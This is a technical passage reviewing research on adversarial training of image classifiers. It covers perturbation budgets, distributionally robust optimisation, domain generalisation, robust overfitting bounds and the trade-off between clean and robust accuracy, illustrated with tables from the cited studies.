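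Building this classifier requires knowing every possible image in each class, which no training set provides. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that robust classification needs more data, and that we may be unable to learn a robust classifier even if one exists and ordinary training generalises well. Shi and colleagues prove that, under conditions on data quality, separation and budget, some networks fit the attacked training set almost perfectly and still have low robust test error. They construct these networks mathematically, so the result does not show that gradient descent finds them.

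The measurement covers only images in the datasets, so other images from the same source could be closer together. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such close pairs must be rare because they hardly appear in the test sets.

### When a perturbation changes what people see

Even if no perturbed image is within the perturbation budget of images from two classes, some may still have the wrong label. A perturbed frog may look like a deer without being close to any deer in the dataset.

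In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues found examples of this on CIFAR-10 well below the limit of 27/255. At 8/255, attacked images looked almost the same as the originals. At 16/255, some attacks on an adversarially trained network made a frog look partly like a deer, and at 32/255 many images appeared to belong to another class. Attacks computed on an ordinary network, or found by random search, could still leave the visible class unchanged at 16/255.

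Image contrast seems to affect how large a perturbation can be before the visible class changes. In their examples, high-contrast images kept their visible class at 24/255, while some low-contrast images lost it at smaller budgets. A single budget can therefore be safe for one image and too large for another, which is one reason for the individual budgets in the previous section. We can't tell from the examples how often the visible class changes at 16/255.

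Addepalli and colleagues compared four training methods at perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. They evaluated the networks with AutoAttack and Square, a random-search attack that tends to preserve what people see. The methods include FAT, which stops an attack early once it has caused a set number of mistakes, and AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights during training. Each cell of the table gives two robust accuracies, the first for training at 8/255 and the second for training at 16/255.

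| Training method | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Square at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.6% → 46.2% | 26.5% → 32.3% |
| FAT | 48.1% → 47.3% | 25.1% → 29.5% |
| TRADES | 49.4% → 35.1% | 27.8% → 18.9% |
| AWP | 49.9% → 40.6% | 28.5% → 24.2% |

With TRADES and AWP, the network trained at 16/255 was less robust even at 16/255. Clean accuracy also fell by 5 to 16 percentage points with all four methods. Addepalli and colleagues blame the wrong labels, but the optimisation may also have failed. They cite Shaeiri and colleagues, who found that standard adversarial training stops making progress early when the perturbations are large. Shaeiri and colleagues instead trained at 8/255 and then briefly at 16/255.

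To test whether better labels help, Addepalli and colleagues developed a method that treats large perturbations in two ways. In half of the training steps, it penalises the attack for visible changes and trains the network to keep its original prediction. In the other half, it allows visible changes and trains the network towards a mix of its predictions for the original image and for a more strongly perturbed version.

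They then removed the penalty and the mixing, so the network had to predict the original class for every perturbation. On a ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 77.2%, and robust accuracy under a strong gradient attack at 8/255 fell from 51.4% to 50.5%. At 16/255, robust accuracy rose from 22.7% to 24.9%. Some of that rise may not be an improvement, because the original label counts as correct even when the perturbed image looks like another class.

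### A guarantee for new distributions

The premise that future inputs resemble the perturbed ones has a formal version called distributionally robust optimisation. It trains the model for the worst distribution of inputs within some distance ρ of the training distribution:

minimise over θ the highest average loss over all distributions P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ

Here P₀ is the training distribution, and D is usually a Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the inputs of one distribution must move to match the other. The average loss on any distribution within ρ of P₀ cannot exceed the highest average loss in this set. A larger ρ extends this guarantee to more distributions, which makes the coverage claim precise.

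A Wasserstein limit applies to the average movement, while the training budget applies to each input separately. Suppose four inputs each lie at distance 1 from the boundary. With a budget of 0.5 for each input, an attacker cannot change any of their predicted labels. If only the average must stay within 0.5, the attacker can move two inputs to the boundary and leave the other two in place, causing mistakes on half of the inputs.

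The guarantee weakens as ρ grows, because the highest loss over a larger set of distributions cannot be lower. It also does not apply if the new distribution lies outside the set. In pixel space, even harmless changes can be large. Adding 0.1 to every colour value brightens an image without changing its class, but moves it about 26/255 in the L-infinity norm. A perturbation budget that covered this change would be more than three times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and would also allow perturbations that change what people see.

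### Creating new domains from one dataset

In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by measuring distance in the features of the network's last hidden layer. Two images with very different pixels can have similar features if the network treats them as the same kind of object. The allowed distributions can therefore include images with larger pixel changes, and the original labels are more likely to stay correct.

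The worst distribution is too hard to compute, so they replaced the limit ρ with a penalty γ on feature distance. A smaller γ corresponds to a larger ρ. The procedure is:

1. Train the network for a short time on the current dataset.
2. Change each sampled image in 15 gradient steps that raise its loss minus γ times the feature-distance cost.
3. Add the changed images to the dataset with their original labels.
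4. Repeat these steps for a chosen number of rounds, then train on the enlarged dataset.

Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other digit collections: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), MNIST-M (digits on coloured backgrounds), SYN (computer-generated digits) and USPS (handwritten digits from post). The table gives the accuracy after four rounds.

| Training | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS |
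|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.3% | 54.8% | 40.6% | 78.9% |
| γ = 10,000 | 34.0% | 57.9% | 44.3% | 78.1% |
| γ = 100 | 32.1% | 57.8% | 43.2% | 77.1% |
| γ = 1 | 33.5% | 58.4% | 44.1% | 76.8% |
| γ = 0.01 | 34.6% | 59.8% | 45.0% | 77.5% |
| γ = 0.0001 | 32.5% | 57.8% | 44.0% | 77.4% |
| γ = 0.000001 | 32.8% | 58.8% | 44.3% | 78.4% |

Accuracy rose on the three collections that differ most from MNIST and fell slightly on USPS, which is very similar to it. Volpi and colleagues attribute the fall to the method's worst-case design, which does not explore the region near MNIST where USPS lies. Adding more distant inputs can therefore improve accuracy on distant data but slightly reduce it on data close to the training set.

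After four rounds, a larger radius gave no steady benefit, although γ varied by a factor of ten billion. After two rounds, accuracy on the three more distant collections was 2 to 3 points higher at the smallest γ than at the largest, but repeated runs often differed by as much. The effect may be weak because the 15 gradient steps limit how far an image can move once the penalty is small.

The number of rounds had a clearer effect. At γ = 1, accuracy on SVHN rose from 28.4% after one round to 33.5% after four. Later rounds can start from images that earlier rounds have already changed, so they can produce images that are further from the originals as well as more varied.

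They also trained networks to label each part of a simulated street scene, with less consistent results. When the training scenes showed a highway at night, the method improved the score in all ten test conditions, which combined two cities with five kinds of weather and lighting. When the training scenes showed one of the cities in spring, it lowered the score in nine of the ten conditions. Whether the new images resemble future ones therefore depends on the starting data as well as the size of the changes.

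Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, tried to push the new images farther from the originals in pixel space while keeping their features similar. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, on the source images. An image that it reconstructs badly is unlike the source, so they also designed the attack to raise the reconstruction error.

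On the same digit task, ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 49.3% over the four test collections, Volpi and colleagues' method reached 54.6%, and the new method reached 59.5%. The new method's average fell to 55.4% without the outward push, but only to 58.7% without the restriction on feature distance. The drop without the outward push is the most direct support here for the idea that more distant training images help with unfamiliar data.

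Accuracy was highest with three new sets of images and fell as Qiao and colleagues added more. It also dropped slightly when they strengthened the outward push beyond its best setting. They suggest that the images had then moved too far from the source and may have left the data manifold.

Their method also improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion. Accuracy rose from 87.8% with ordinary training to 90.5% at the mildest of five corruption levels, and from 56.1% to 65.6% at the most severe. The gain was larger on heavier corruption, as expected if the coverage claim is right, but the whole training method differs in this comparison, not only the distance.

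### Adversarial images as extra data

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained on both clean and adversarial images to improve ordinary image recognition. Their method, AdvProp, gives each kind of image its own batch normalisation layers. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which describes a faster version, explains that the two kinds have different distributions, so sharing these layers would mix their statistics.

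AdvProp improved the results of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, much more on unfamiliar images than on the original ImageNet test set. The improvement was 0.7% on ImageNet, compared with 6.5% on ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs), 7.0% on ImageNet-A (difficult natural photographs) and 4.8% on Stylized-ImageNet (images with altered textures).

The separate layers are evidence against a simple version of the coverage claim, because they would be less necessary if perturbed images resembled ordinary test images. The network may still learn useful features from adversarial images, which would explain how they can help despite having a different distribution. But the comparison with ordinary training does not show whether larger perturbations lead to better features than smaller ones.

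Experiments on transfer learning, which adapts a network trained on one task to another, give similar evidence. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared robust and ordinary ImageNet networks on 12 classification tasks, on object detection and on outlining individual objects. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones despite being less accurate on ImageNet. Adversarial training can therefore give a network features that are more useful for other tasks even when it reduces accuracy on the original one.

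This result is weaker evidence that perturbations cover future inputs, because a transferred network receives labelled examples from the new task. Its features can be useful even if the new inputs don't resemble the ImageNet perturbations. Learning to ignore unstable details might both make a network's boundary more distant and help it transfer well.

### Perturbations of a different kind

A network trained against one attack may later face another. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that if the training attack could have produced every perturbation available to the new attacker, the expected loss under the new attack is no higher than under the training attack. The loss at a given training budget is therefore an upper bound on the loss at any smaller budget in the same norm. This argument gives no guarantee if the new attacker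 can produce perturbations that the training attack could not.

Covering an attack is also not enough if the network does badly on new images. Dai and colleagues split the difference between the loss on new images under the new attack and the loss on the training images under the training attack into two parts:

difference = effect of changing the attack + robust gap

The robust gap remains even when changing the attack adds nothing. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, it was 49 percentage points. The loss was low throughout the boxes around the training images, but not throughout the boxes around the test images.

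For an attack outside the training budget, Dai and colleagues bound the effect using the network's features. They define variation as the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images. If the loss changes by at most a times the change in the network's output, and the output by at most b times the change in the features, then

effect of changing the attack ≤ a × b × variation under the new attack

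With a = 1, b = 2 and a variation of 0.3, changing the attack can add at most 0.6 to the loss. The variation under an unknown attack cannot be measured during training, so it is assumed to be small whenever the variation under the training attack is small. For features that are linear in the input, for example, doubling the radius of an L2 attack doubles the variation.

Dai and colleagues added a penalty on feature variation to adversarial training, and robustness to unforeseen attacks improved on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. This suggests that making a network's features vary less under the training perturbations can improve its robustness to attacks outside that set, without training on larger perturbations.

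Increasing the training budget may never cover every attack in a different norm. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trained networks against L-infinity attacks of 4/255 and tested them against other attacks, including L2 attacks of length 2 and L1 attacks of length 75. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so the L1 attacker can switch 75 colour values from zero to their maximum, and the L2 attacker can switch four. To include these changes, an L-infinity budget must allow every colour value to change by its full range, which would let any image become any other.

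The study covered six datasets, 40 pretrained networks, two training losses and three ways of adapting the networks, giving 1,440 configurations. It tested each on clean images, three kinds of adversarial attack and common corruptions such as blur and noise. Accuracy varied substantially with the choice of network, loss and adaptation method. Convolutional networks pretrained with labels on large datasets often did best, and TRADES did better overall than standard adversarial training.

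All the configurations used the same training budget, so the study cannot show whether a larger one would help, though it does show that networks with the same budget can differ greatly on unfamiliar perturbations. Its corruptions were also artificial, and it cites earlier evidence that, for networks trained from scratch, robustness to such corruptions is only weakly related to robustness to natural changes in the data. The relationship is stronger when tests include many kinds of corruption.

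Addepalli and colleagues compared AWP with their own method, which increases the training budget to 16/255 and allows for changes in the visible class. On a WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10, their method had a robust accuracy of 64.1% under L2 attacks of length 0.5, compared with 60.7% for AWP. Under L1 attacks of length 5, it had 45.7%, compared with 37.3%. Its accuracy on common corruptions was only slightly higher, at 76.8% compared with 75.8%. The larger budget may have contributed to these gains, but the methods also use different attacks and training targets, so the comparison does not isolate the budget's effect.

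## How performance changes as the training budget grows

Whether a larger training budget helps depends on what we measure. As the training budget grows, clean accuracy usually falls, while robust accuracy at a fixed test budget rises slightly and then falls. If the test budget grows too, robust accuracy falls steeply, but mostly because the attack gets stronger.

### Clean error, bias and variance

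In *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 20/255. Clean test error grew with the budget, even at budgets where the network made almost no mistakes on its attacked training images.

This is a problem for the distance claim. If robust training error is below 2%, the attack finds no boundary point within the budget for at least 98% of the training images. Within this range, a larger budget therefore means a larger apparent minimum distance to the boundary for nearly all of them, yet clean test error gets worse. The true distances may be shorter, because a ten-step attack can miss nearby boundary points.

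To find out where the extra error comes from, Yu and colleagues split it into two parts. The bias is the squared error of the average prediction over many possible training sets, and the variance is how much individual predictions spread around that average:

expected squared error = bias + variance

For example, suppose half of all training sets produce a network that gives a photograph of a cat a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", and the other half produce one that gives 50% to each. The average prediction is 70% and 30%. The bias is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, the variance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and the expected squared error is 0.26. Yu and colleagues estimated the bias and variance by splitting the training set in two and training a network on each half.

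The bias rose throughout the range of budgets and made up most of the error. The variance rose and then fell, peaking near the robust interpolation threshold, which Yu and colleagues define as the smallest budget at which robust training error exceeds 2%. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and on ten classes of ImageNet, and with L2 attacks.

Networks that fit their training set usually have low bias and high variance, so a large bias is surprising. Here, networks trained on different images tend to make the same errors. Yu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training strongly favours certain solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

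The variance peak resembles an earlier finding that, in ordinary training, variance peaks when a network is just wide enough to fit its training set. Narrowing a network and raising its training budget both make the training set harder to fit.

Stopping training halfway, after 100 passes through the data, lowered the total error at small budgets by reducing the variance, although the bias rose slightly. Widening the network also reduced the variance, but beyond a certain width it barely changed the bias.

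### Simple models that reproduce the pattern

A simple model of adversarial training should reproduce both curves, and Yu and colleagues used this to test several common explanations.

| Setting | Bias as the perturbation grows | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on images | Rises | Rises, then falls |
| New Gaussian noise at every training step | Rises | Rises, then falls |
| Gaussian noise added once, before training | Rises | Keeps rising |
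| Box example, up to 5 dimensions | Rises | Keeps rising |
| Box example, 10 or more dimensions | Rises | Rises, then falls |
| Logistic regression, two Gaussian clouds | Falls slightly, then rises | Rises, then falls |
| Logistic regression, one robust feature | Falls slightly, then rises | Rises, then falls |

A common way to picture adversarial training is to draw a box around each training point that contains its allowed perturbations. The boundary has to wind between boxes of different classes, and larger boxes make it more jagged. In two dimensions, with 20 training points, Yu and colleagues found that different random samples produced very different jagged boundaries, so the variance kept rising as the boxes grew. Variance in image networks does not follow this pattern, so the two-dimensional picture is a poor guide to why their clean error grows.

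The pattern also appears in logistic regression, so it does not require a curved boundary. It does not require an attacker either, because new random noise at each step also produces it. Fixed noise does not produce it, so it seems to matter that the perturbations change during training. That is compatible with the coverage claim, but it explains only the shape of the curves, and clean error still rises.

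### Training slightly above the test budget

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, tested whether it is best to train at exactly the test budget. On CIFAR-10, they raised the training budget to 1.1 and 1.2 times 8/255 while still attacking at 8/255. They used a WideResNet-28-10, with and without 500,000 additional unlabelled images.

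| Training budget | Clean | Robust at 8/255 | Clean, extra images | Robust at 8/255, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.9% | 50.8% | 90.9% | 58.4% |
| 8.8/255 | 82.1% | 51.7% | 90.2% | 58.7% |
| 9.6/255 | 83.6% | 51.8% | 89.4% | 58.8% |

The largest of the three budgets gave the best robust accuracy in both settings, but the gains were only 1.0 and 0.4 points. Robust accuracy at 8/255 varied by about 0.2 points over ten runs. At each larger budget, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one that was more robust on separate validation images, so the gain of 0.4 points could be due to chance and selection. They call the improvement marginal.

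The trend does not continue at much larger training budgets. Addepalli and colleagues found that standard adversarial training at 16/255 gave lower robust accuracy at 8/255 than training at 8/255 did. Although the results come from different networks, together they suggest that the best training budget is a little above the test budget.

One possible reason is that the boundary tends to be closer to test images than to training images. If training leaves the boundary just beyond 8/255 from many training images, as Risse and colleagues suspected in their own networks, it may be just within 8/255 of similar test images. Training with a slightly larger budget would move it farther from them. This would also explain why the gain was smaller with extra training images, which reduce the difference between training and test performance.

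TRADES did not benefit in the same way. Gowal and colleagues suggest this may be because it already balances clean and robust accuracy directly. Other changes mattered more than the budget. Averaging the network's weights over training added 1.4 points to robust accuracy without extra images, and using extra images added 7.6 points.

### Raising both budgets together

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) raised both budgets together for several fast training methods on CIFAR-10. SORA is a one-step form of adversarial training that adjusts its step size according to how close to linear the loss is around the training images.

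The first two results columns below are for SORA networks trained at each budget. The last column is for a network trained at 8/255 and attacked at the budget shown, with values interpolated from attacks at 3, 5, 9, 13 and 17/255.

| Budget | Clean, trained at this budget | Robust, trained and attacked at this budget | Robust, trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.9% | 66.9% | about 66% |
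| 8/255 | 79.9% | 48.6% | about 49% |
| 12/255 | 72.2% | 37.3% | about 32% |
| 16/255 | 67.7% | 27.1% | about 18% |

The attack in the second results column appears to use the same budget as training, because a network trained at 4/255 would be very unlikely to reach 66.9% under an attack of 8/255 when the one trained at 8/255 reached only 48.6%.

Against a 16/255 attack, training at 16/255 instead of 8/255 raised robust accuracy by about nine points but lowered clean accuracy by 12. Robust accuracy still fell by 21.5 points when both the training and attack budgets doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, but it would have fallen by about 31 points if only the attack budget had doubled. Against a 4/255 attack, training at 4/255 instead of 8/255 made little difference to robust accuracy but raised clean accuracy by eight points.

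Some of the other methods failed at large budgets. At 16/255, MultiGrad had 74.9% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and ATAS had 83.9% clean and 8.9% robust accuracy. These failures look like the catastrophic overfitting that one-step training attacks can cause. N-FGSM, which adds more random noise before its single step, kept 29.2% robust accuracy, slightly more than SORA, but had only 61.2% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy can therefore fall at a large budget because the training method fails, as well as because the task is difficult.

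### Robust overfitting grows with the budget

In robust overfitting, robust test accuracy falls while robust training accuracy still rises. This happens more slowly than catastrophic overfitting. In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) observed robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet. When they trained at a constant learning rate with budgets from 2/255 to 10/255, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger budgets.

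Their explanation uses stability, which measures how much the trained parameters change if we replace one training example. If two training runs use datasets that differ in a single image and produce almost the same network, neither network can depend much on that image, so the generalisation gap must be small.

For a smooth, convex loss without an attacker, a sufficiently small gradient step on the same image cannot push the two runs apart. Only the replaced image can, and training selects it about once in every n steps. An attacker changes this. Even if the two networks are nearly identical, their worst perturbations of the same image can be up to 2ε apart, so their gradients can differ noticeably. Every step can then add to the difference between the runs. After T steps of size α, Xiao and colleagues obtain

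robust gap ≤ L × (2L_z ε + 2L/n) × αT

Here L bounds how fast the loss changes with the parameters, and L_z bounds how fast the loss's parameter gradient changes with the input. The robust gap in this formula is a difference in loss, not accuracy.

With L = 1, 50,000 examples and 2L_z ε = 0.001, the attack contributes 0.001 per unit of αT, which is 25 times the 0.00004 contributed by the replaced image. The attack term doubles when the attack budget doubles, and it keeps growing with training time. By contrast, the Rademacher bound described earlier grew by only about 3% when the attack budget went from zero to 8/255.

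The formula also supports stopping early, because longer training reduces the optimisation error but increases the bound on the gap. When the attack term dominates, the best number of steps is proportional to 1/√ε, so quadrupling the budget ε halves that number. Averaging the parameters over the whole training run halves the bound on the gap without changing the bound on the optimisation error.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for some convex losses, where the attack makes the parameters of the two runs differ by at least a constant times εα√T. Their upper bound is proportional to εαT. They suggest from these bounds that robust test accuracy falls at a rate between ε√T and εT. In their experiments, the fall was closer to linear in T at small budgets and closer to √T at large ones. But the lower bound concerns the parameters, and a large change in parameters need not reduce accuracy.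 Deep networks also violate the convexity assumption, although Xiao and colleagues derive a similar upper bound without it.

Another reason for caution about the bound is that its attack term does not shrink as the number of examples grows. Extra images raised robust accuracy considerably in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, although the term taken alone would suggest that more data cannot reduce this part of the gap. The bound describes the worst case and does not show how much of the measured gap comes from instability.

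### Useful but fragile features

One explanation for the loss of clean accuracy is that adversarial training makes a network ignore useful information. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that some features predict the label well on ordinary data but are easy for an attacker to reverse, so a robust classifier cannot rely on them.

For example, suppose each input has one strong feature, which equals the true label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. It also has 100 weak features, each equal to 0.3 times the label plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The sum of the weak features averages 30 times the label, with a standard deviation of 10, so a classifier that uses the sign of this sum is 99.9% accurate. An L-infinity attack of size 0.6 changes the average to −30 times the label and reduces the accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses the sign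 of the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

At a budget of 0.3 or more, an attacker can make the weak features look the same in both classes, so no classifier can get reliable information from them. Below 0.3 they are still useful, but less so as the budget grows. If real images have many features of different strengths, this explanation implies that clean accuracy should fall gradually as a larger budget makes more of them unusable. More training examples would not prevent this loss of accuracy, because the attacker would still control the weak features even with unlimited data.

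The bias curve for image networks fits this prediction. The model in the last row of the table of simple models is also based on the one from Tsipras and colleagues. It has one robust feature and 99 weak ones, and it reproduces the variance peak. But logistic regression on two Gaussian clouds also produces the peak, without a designated robust feature. The bias and variance curves are therefore compatible with the fragile-feature explanation but do not rule out others.

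### Too little data

A second explanation is that robust classification needs more examples. As described earlier, Schmidt and colleagues proved this for two Gaussian clouds. We can see why by calculating the accuracy of a simple classifier.

Suppose each input has 10,000 values, each equal to the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 5. The classifier multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average of the results as its weights. The ideal weights are all equal to 1, but with few examples the learned weights are very noisy. The table gives approximate accuracies under an L-infinity attack of size 0.5.

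| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 29% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99% |

On a clean input, the errors in the weights mostly cancel because the noise in the input is unrelated to them. An attacker can shift every input value in the direction that makes a mistake more likely, so the errors add up. One training example is enough for clean accuracy, but robust accuracy requires enough examples to average away most of the noise in the weights.

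This example explains a large robust gap, but not a fall in clean accuracy. To address that, Raghunathan and colleagues later constructed a problem in which the best classifier is both accurate and robust, but adversarial training on a small dataset still increases clean error. In this problem, the trade-off disappears with enough data, and unlabelled data can help.

Experiments with extra images suggest that the amount of training data matters. When Gowal and colleagues trained networks at a budget of 8/255, adding the 500,000 unlabelled images raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 90.9% and also raised robust accuracy. They used labels predicted by an ordinary classifier for these images. Yu and colleagues found that extra unlabelled images substantially reduced both bias and variance, while starting from a network already adversarially trained on other data mainly reduced bias.

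More data reduces bias in this study, even though a shortage of data is usually associated with variance. Bias here means the error of the average network trained on sets of a given size. If small training sets consistently lead to the same mistakes, those mistakes count as bias, and a larger set can correct them.

The extra images also have to be relevant. Gowal and colleagues selected images by how confidently an ordinary classifier assigned them to a CIFAR-10 class. Robust accuracy rose from 57.3% with 200,000 such images to 59.1% with 500,000, then fell slightly to 58.9% with a million. The largest set included images less likely to belong to any of the ten classes. Even with extra images, clean accuracy remained below the 95.9% they report for an ordinary classifier, so the extra data reduced the trade-off without removing it.

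### Smoother scores

Wen and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2020. Adversarial training makes a network's features change more slowly in all directions. This helps against attacks but also brings the scores of different classes closer together. Samples then crowd around the decision boundary, and those that were already difficult end up on the wrong side.

This can be reconciled with Paiton and colleagues' experiments, in which adversarial training moved the boundary much farther from the images, if "near the boundary" refers to the scores. An image can be closer to a tie in score but have a larger guaranteed distance in input space. Suppose an image has a score margin of 20 that can fall by at most 40 per unit of distance, so its certified radius is 0.5. If training reduces the margin to 4 and the maximum rate to 2, the radius becomes 2.

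Smoother scores would also raise the bias in Yu and colleagues' measurements, which use predicted probabilities. In a two-class problem, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 99% has a squared error of 0.0002, while one that gives it 60% has a squared error of 0.32, although both choose the right label. Lower confidence on correctly classified images could therefore explain part of the rise in bias, but not all of it, because the error rate on clean images also rose.

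The three explanations can all be true at once. A network may need more data to find features that survive an attack, and it may give smoother scores because it no longer uses fragile ones. The explanations are easiest to tell apart when there is a lot of relevant data. The loss of clean accuracy should then disappear if it comes from a shortage of data, but some of it should remain if it comes from giving up fragile features. For the images in standard datasets, the class separation measured by Yang and colleagues suggests that a classifier could be accurate and robust at the usual budgets, although training still has to find such a classifier.

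### How far the best boundary moves

All three explanations concern what a network learns, but not how much the budget changes the best possible classifier. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) answers that question for two classes when the decision boundary can take any shape. It compares the boundary that minimises clean error with the one that minimises robust error at budget ε.

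They prove that, within any bounded region, the distance between the two boundaries is at most

- a constant times ε if the clean boundary is smooth;
- a constant times √ε if the clean boundary may have corners.

The two cases differ because of the length of the decision boundary. An attacker can change the label of any input within ε of the boundary, so robust error is roughly clean error plus ε times the boundary's length, weighted by how much data lies nearby. Shortening the boundary lowers robust error but makes the model misclassify some clean inputs.

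In two dimensions, cutting off a corner at a distance h from its tip shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to h, which reduces robust error by about εh. The removed area is proportional to h², and the advantage of the correct class there is proportional to h, so clean error rises by about h³. The two changes balance when h is about √ε. Moving a section of a smooth curve inwards by h shortens it by an amount proportional to h times the curvature and raises clean error by about h² per unit of length, so the balance is at h proportional to ε.

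A disc makes the smooth case concrete. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a disc of radius 2, and an input at distance s from the centre belongs to the outer class with probability s/2. The best clean boundary is a circle of radius 1. For an L2 attack, setting the derivative of robust error to zero gives a circle of radius r, where

r(1 − r) = ε(1 + ε)

| Budget | Radius of best circle | Clean error | Robust error |
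|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 25.1% | 27.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.87 | 25.4% | 29.9% |
| 0.15 | 0.78 | 26.0% | 32.2% |

The circle shrinks by slightly more than the budget, but clean error barely changes because the inputs between the old and new boundaries are almost equally likely to belong to either class. Once the budget exceeds about 0.18, the best classifier changes abruptly from a circle to one that assigns every input to the outer class, which gives an error of 33.3% with or without an attack.

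The shift grows with the number of dimensions. For a ball in d dimensions with the same class probabilities near its surface, the shift is about (d − 1)ε when (d − 1)ε is small. The constant in the theorem for smooth boundaries is also proportional to d if other properties of the data stay fixed. The theorem's bound is still much better than an earlier one proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). With ε = 0.01 and d = 20, ε^(1/(d+2)) is 0.81, while √ε is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, before multiplying by constants.

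The theorem assumes that both classes have continuous densities and that data can occur anywhere, so the classes meet at the boundary. It does not apply to classes separated by an empty gap, where one boundary can be both accurate and robust if the gap is wide enough.

Morris and colleagues contrast their result with Nakkiran's earlier work, which showed that linear classifiers cannot always achieve both low clean error and low robust error. Nakkiran attributed this to the classifiers being too simple. The new theorem supports that interpretation for small budgets, since a sufficiently flexible classifier can become robust by moving its boundary only a short distance.

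Learning that boundary from examples is much harder. The version of the theorem for finite datasets requires at least about ε^(−Cd) examples, where C is between 1.5 and 3. With C = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 examples in two dimensions and 10⁴⁰ in 20. For image data, the theorem therefore guarantees that the best boundary stays close, but not that adversarial training on a realistic number of examples will find it.
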